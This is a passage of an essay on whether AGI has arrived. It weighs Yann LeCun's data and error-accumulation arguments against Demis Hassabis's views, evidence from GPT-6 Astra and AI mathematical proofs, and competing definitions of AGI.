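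A more serious problem is that people born blind receive none of this data and still develop human-level intelligence. They learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement. Each ear's auditory nerve has only about 30,000 fibers, compared with about a million in each optic nerve. So a child may well need to interact with the world to develop human-level intelligence, but doesn't need 100 terabytes of visual data.

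Hassabis has a different reply. At Stanford he said that the biggest scientific surprise of the previous 15 years had been how much a system could learn from text on the internet without acting in the world. One of his explanations is that language is more grounded in reality than linguists probably thought. Another is that people who rate a model's answers during training pass on a little of their experience of the world.

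Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers predicting the next word a special task because it can require almost any kind of knowledge. For example, a model that has to finish the sentence "She pushed the glass off the table and it..." will do better if it has learned something about gravity and glass. This makes it hard to accept the general claim that language is easy, although knowing that a glass will break doesn't give a system the ability to catch it.

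LeCun's conclusion is also narrower than it seems, because leading models don't train on text alone. They also work with images, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes one that operates a computer much as a person does. Even if text alone will never be enough, these models could still reach the human level. LeCun doesn't think they will, but the calculation about the four-year-old can't show that.

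The child's advantage is clearer when the comparison covers only language. A four-year-old can hold a conversation after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words. Joscha Bach, one of the early researchers on AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people and would have read far less. That is a reason to think current models learn inefficiently, but a company that can afford the data may reach the same level anyway.

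### Do errors build up?

LeCun's other well-known argument, which he explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, is that a language model's mistakes accumulate. Each token a model produces has some chance of taking the answer outside the range of acceptable ones. If that chance is e for every token, the chances are independent, and the model can never recover, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is (1 − e)^n.

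The chance that an answer is acceptable falls quickly as the answer gets longer, as it does for a person doing a long calculation by hand. With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has almost none.

The weak assumption is that the model can't recover from a mistake. Models that reason at length often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. If a model caught and repaired 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate in this example would be one in 100,000, and the chance of producing 10,000 tokens without an unrepaired error would be about 90 percent.

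An outside check can help even more. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a proof has a one in 20 chance of being correct, and a proof-checking program can identify the correct ones. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 99.4 percent. Few kinds of work have a checker this reliable, which may be part of the reason AI has advanced faster in mathematics and software than elsewhere.

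LeCun's own approach has the same difficulty, because a world model that predicts a long series of steps also builds each prediction on the last. This is partly why AMI Labs' system plans at several time scales. If compounding errors ruled out language models in principle, they would also rule out world models.

Figures for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, allow a rough test. According to 虎嗅's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50 percent success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80 percent.

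LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate and no recovery from errors. Under those assumptions, a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on 70-minute tasks would succeed only 10 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, but Astra succeeds 50 percent of the time. Its success does fall as tasks get longer, as LeCun expects, but much more slowly than his formula predicts. Astra may be recovering from some of its errors. The slower decline could also occur if some tasks are hard for Astra at any length and others are easy.

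LeCun's worry still matters in practice. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five can leave Astra to work alone for about an hour, not a day and a half.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

Mathematics is the hardest evidence for LeCun to explain, because a long proof fails if a single necessary step is wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to even approximately solve many optimization problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If errors inevitably built up as LeCun's formula describes, language models should have been especially bad at long proofs.

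He accepted some of this in Seoul when he made an exception for mathematics and software, but that exception is large. A system that can only repeat what people already know wouldn't find a new construction in any field.

The proofs fit Hassabis's expectations better. He said at Davos that mathematics and coding were easier to automate because a computer can verify the results. He thought it would be much harder for AI to come up with a good question or theory. Both proofs solved problems that people had posed, like those AI had solved earlier. But inventing a construction to answer someone else's question already takes some originality, so his remaining requirement, that AI come up with the question or theory itself, looks less remote than it did in January.

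Agents are another problem for LeCun's argument. At Davos he said he couldn't imagine building agentic systems that couldn't predict the consequences of their actions, and he thought current systems couldn't build the world models needed for such predictions. Ten months later Fable completed two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard. Either agents can do a good deal without predicting consequences, or language models have learned to predict some of them. LeCun would have to give up part of his argument in either case.

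Agents can still show very poor judgment. The Huxiu commentary describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave requests without considering the effects, and lost $62,000 in four months. LeCun says language models are bad at predicting the results of such decisions, though one case isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

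LeCun's position is strongest on the physical world. He complained at Davos that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody had domestic robots or level-five self-driving cars. A level-five car could drive anywhere a person could, just as a teenager who has learned to drive in one city can drive in another the next day. Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried passengers without a driver since 2020, but its cars are level four because they only drive within areas it has prepared for.

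The smaller versions of Meta's RoboJEPA often failed at grasping and lifting objects, which is still a serious test in robotics. These results don't contradict LeCun, who was still saying in Seoul that robots needed a completely new kind of AI system that would let them carry out actions they had not trained for.

Whether slow progress in robotics delays AGI depends on the definition. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the World Economic Forum's council on AGI, says the council's working definition covers tasks "in a range of digital settings", so a system could meet it even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. Someone who thinks AGI should be able to do housework will expect it to arrive later, even if they agree with Larsen about what AI can do now.

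### Has AGI already arrived?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also said, more plainly, "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026), though he left others to decide for themselves. He told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra.

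OpenAI's leaders did not use the term "AGI" consistently. AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* reports that the launch came days after Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Brockman himself called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

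Astra doesn't seem to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work. In results Anthropic published in November, Astra completed about 21 percent of Remote Labor Index projects to a professional standard. The index also leaves out all physical work.

OpenAI has another definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is harder to test. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation, who asks which humans this means, what the systems must be smarter at, and what tools and memory they may use. Astra is better than most people at mathematics but slower to realize that a shop can't stay open without staff, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

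Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age he was sure someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but this is a very strict standard for AGI, because a single odd gap would disqualify a machine that could do nearly every job.

Different standards put the arrival of AGI years apart:

| Who | What counts as AGI | When |
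|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | A system that can do many things it wasn't directly trained to do | By 2023 |
| Brockman | A system that is generally smarter than humans | About September 2026 |
| Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of great scientists | 2028 or 2029 |
| Walsh | A system that matches all human cognitive abilities, with no trivial gaps | No date given |

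The people in the table may also disagree about how fast AI is improving, but their views on AGI could differ even if they agreed about that. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing systems that already existed, and Hassabis could accept their description without calling the systems AGI.

Standards for AGI also change as machines improve. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, said in May that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. He now thinks they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. Skeptics are often accused of raising the standard as models improve, but Vinyals builds these models. People may find it easier to see what general intelligence requires once they have a machine that can do some of it.

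LeCun had discussed the same question in July, two months before Astra's release. He and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a colleague at New York University who co-wrote the study of no free lunch theorems and simple patterns, had an exchange about whether AI had already passed AGI. LeCun finds the question odd because he doesn't think general intelligence exists. He can still ask whether machines have reached the human level, and he answers no.

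The Huxiu commentary treats the disagreement as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, on the grounds that the argument would stop if a machine had crossed the threshold. But LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether even humans, who are far more familiar to them, have general intelligence, so people could go on arguing about whether a machine has it no matter how capable the machine became.
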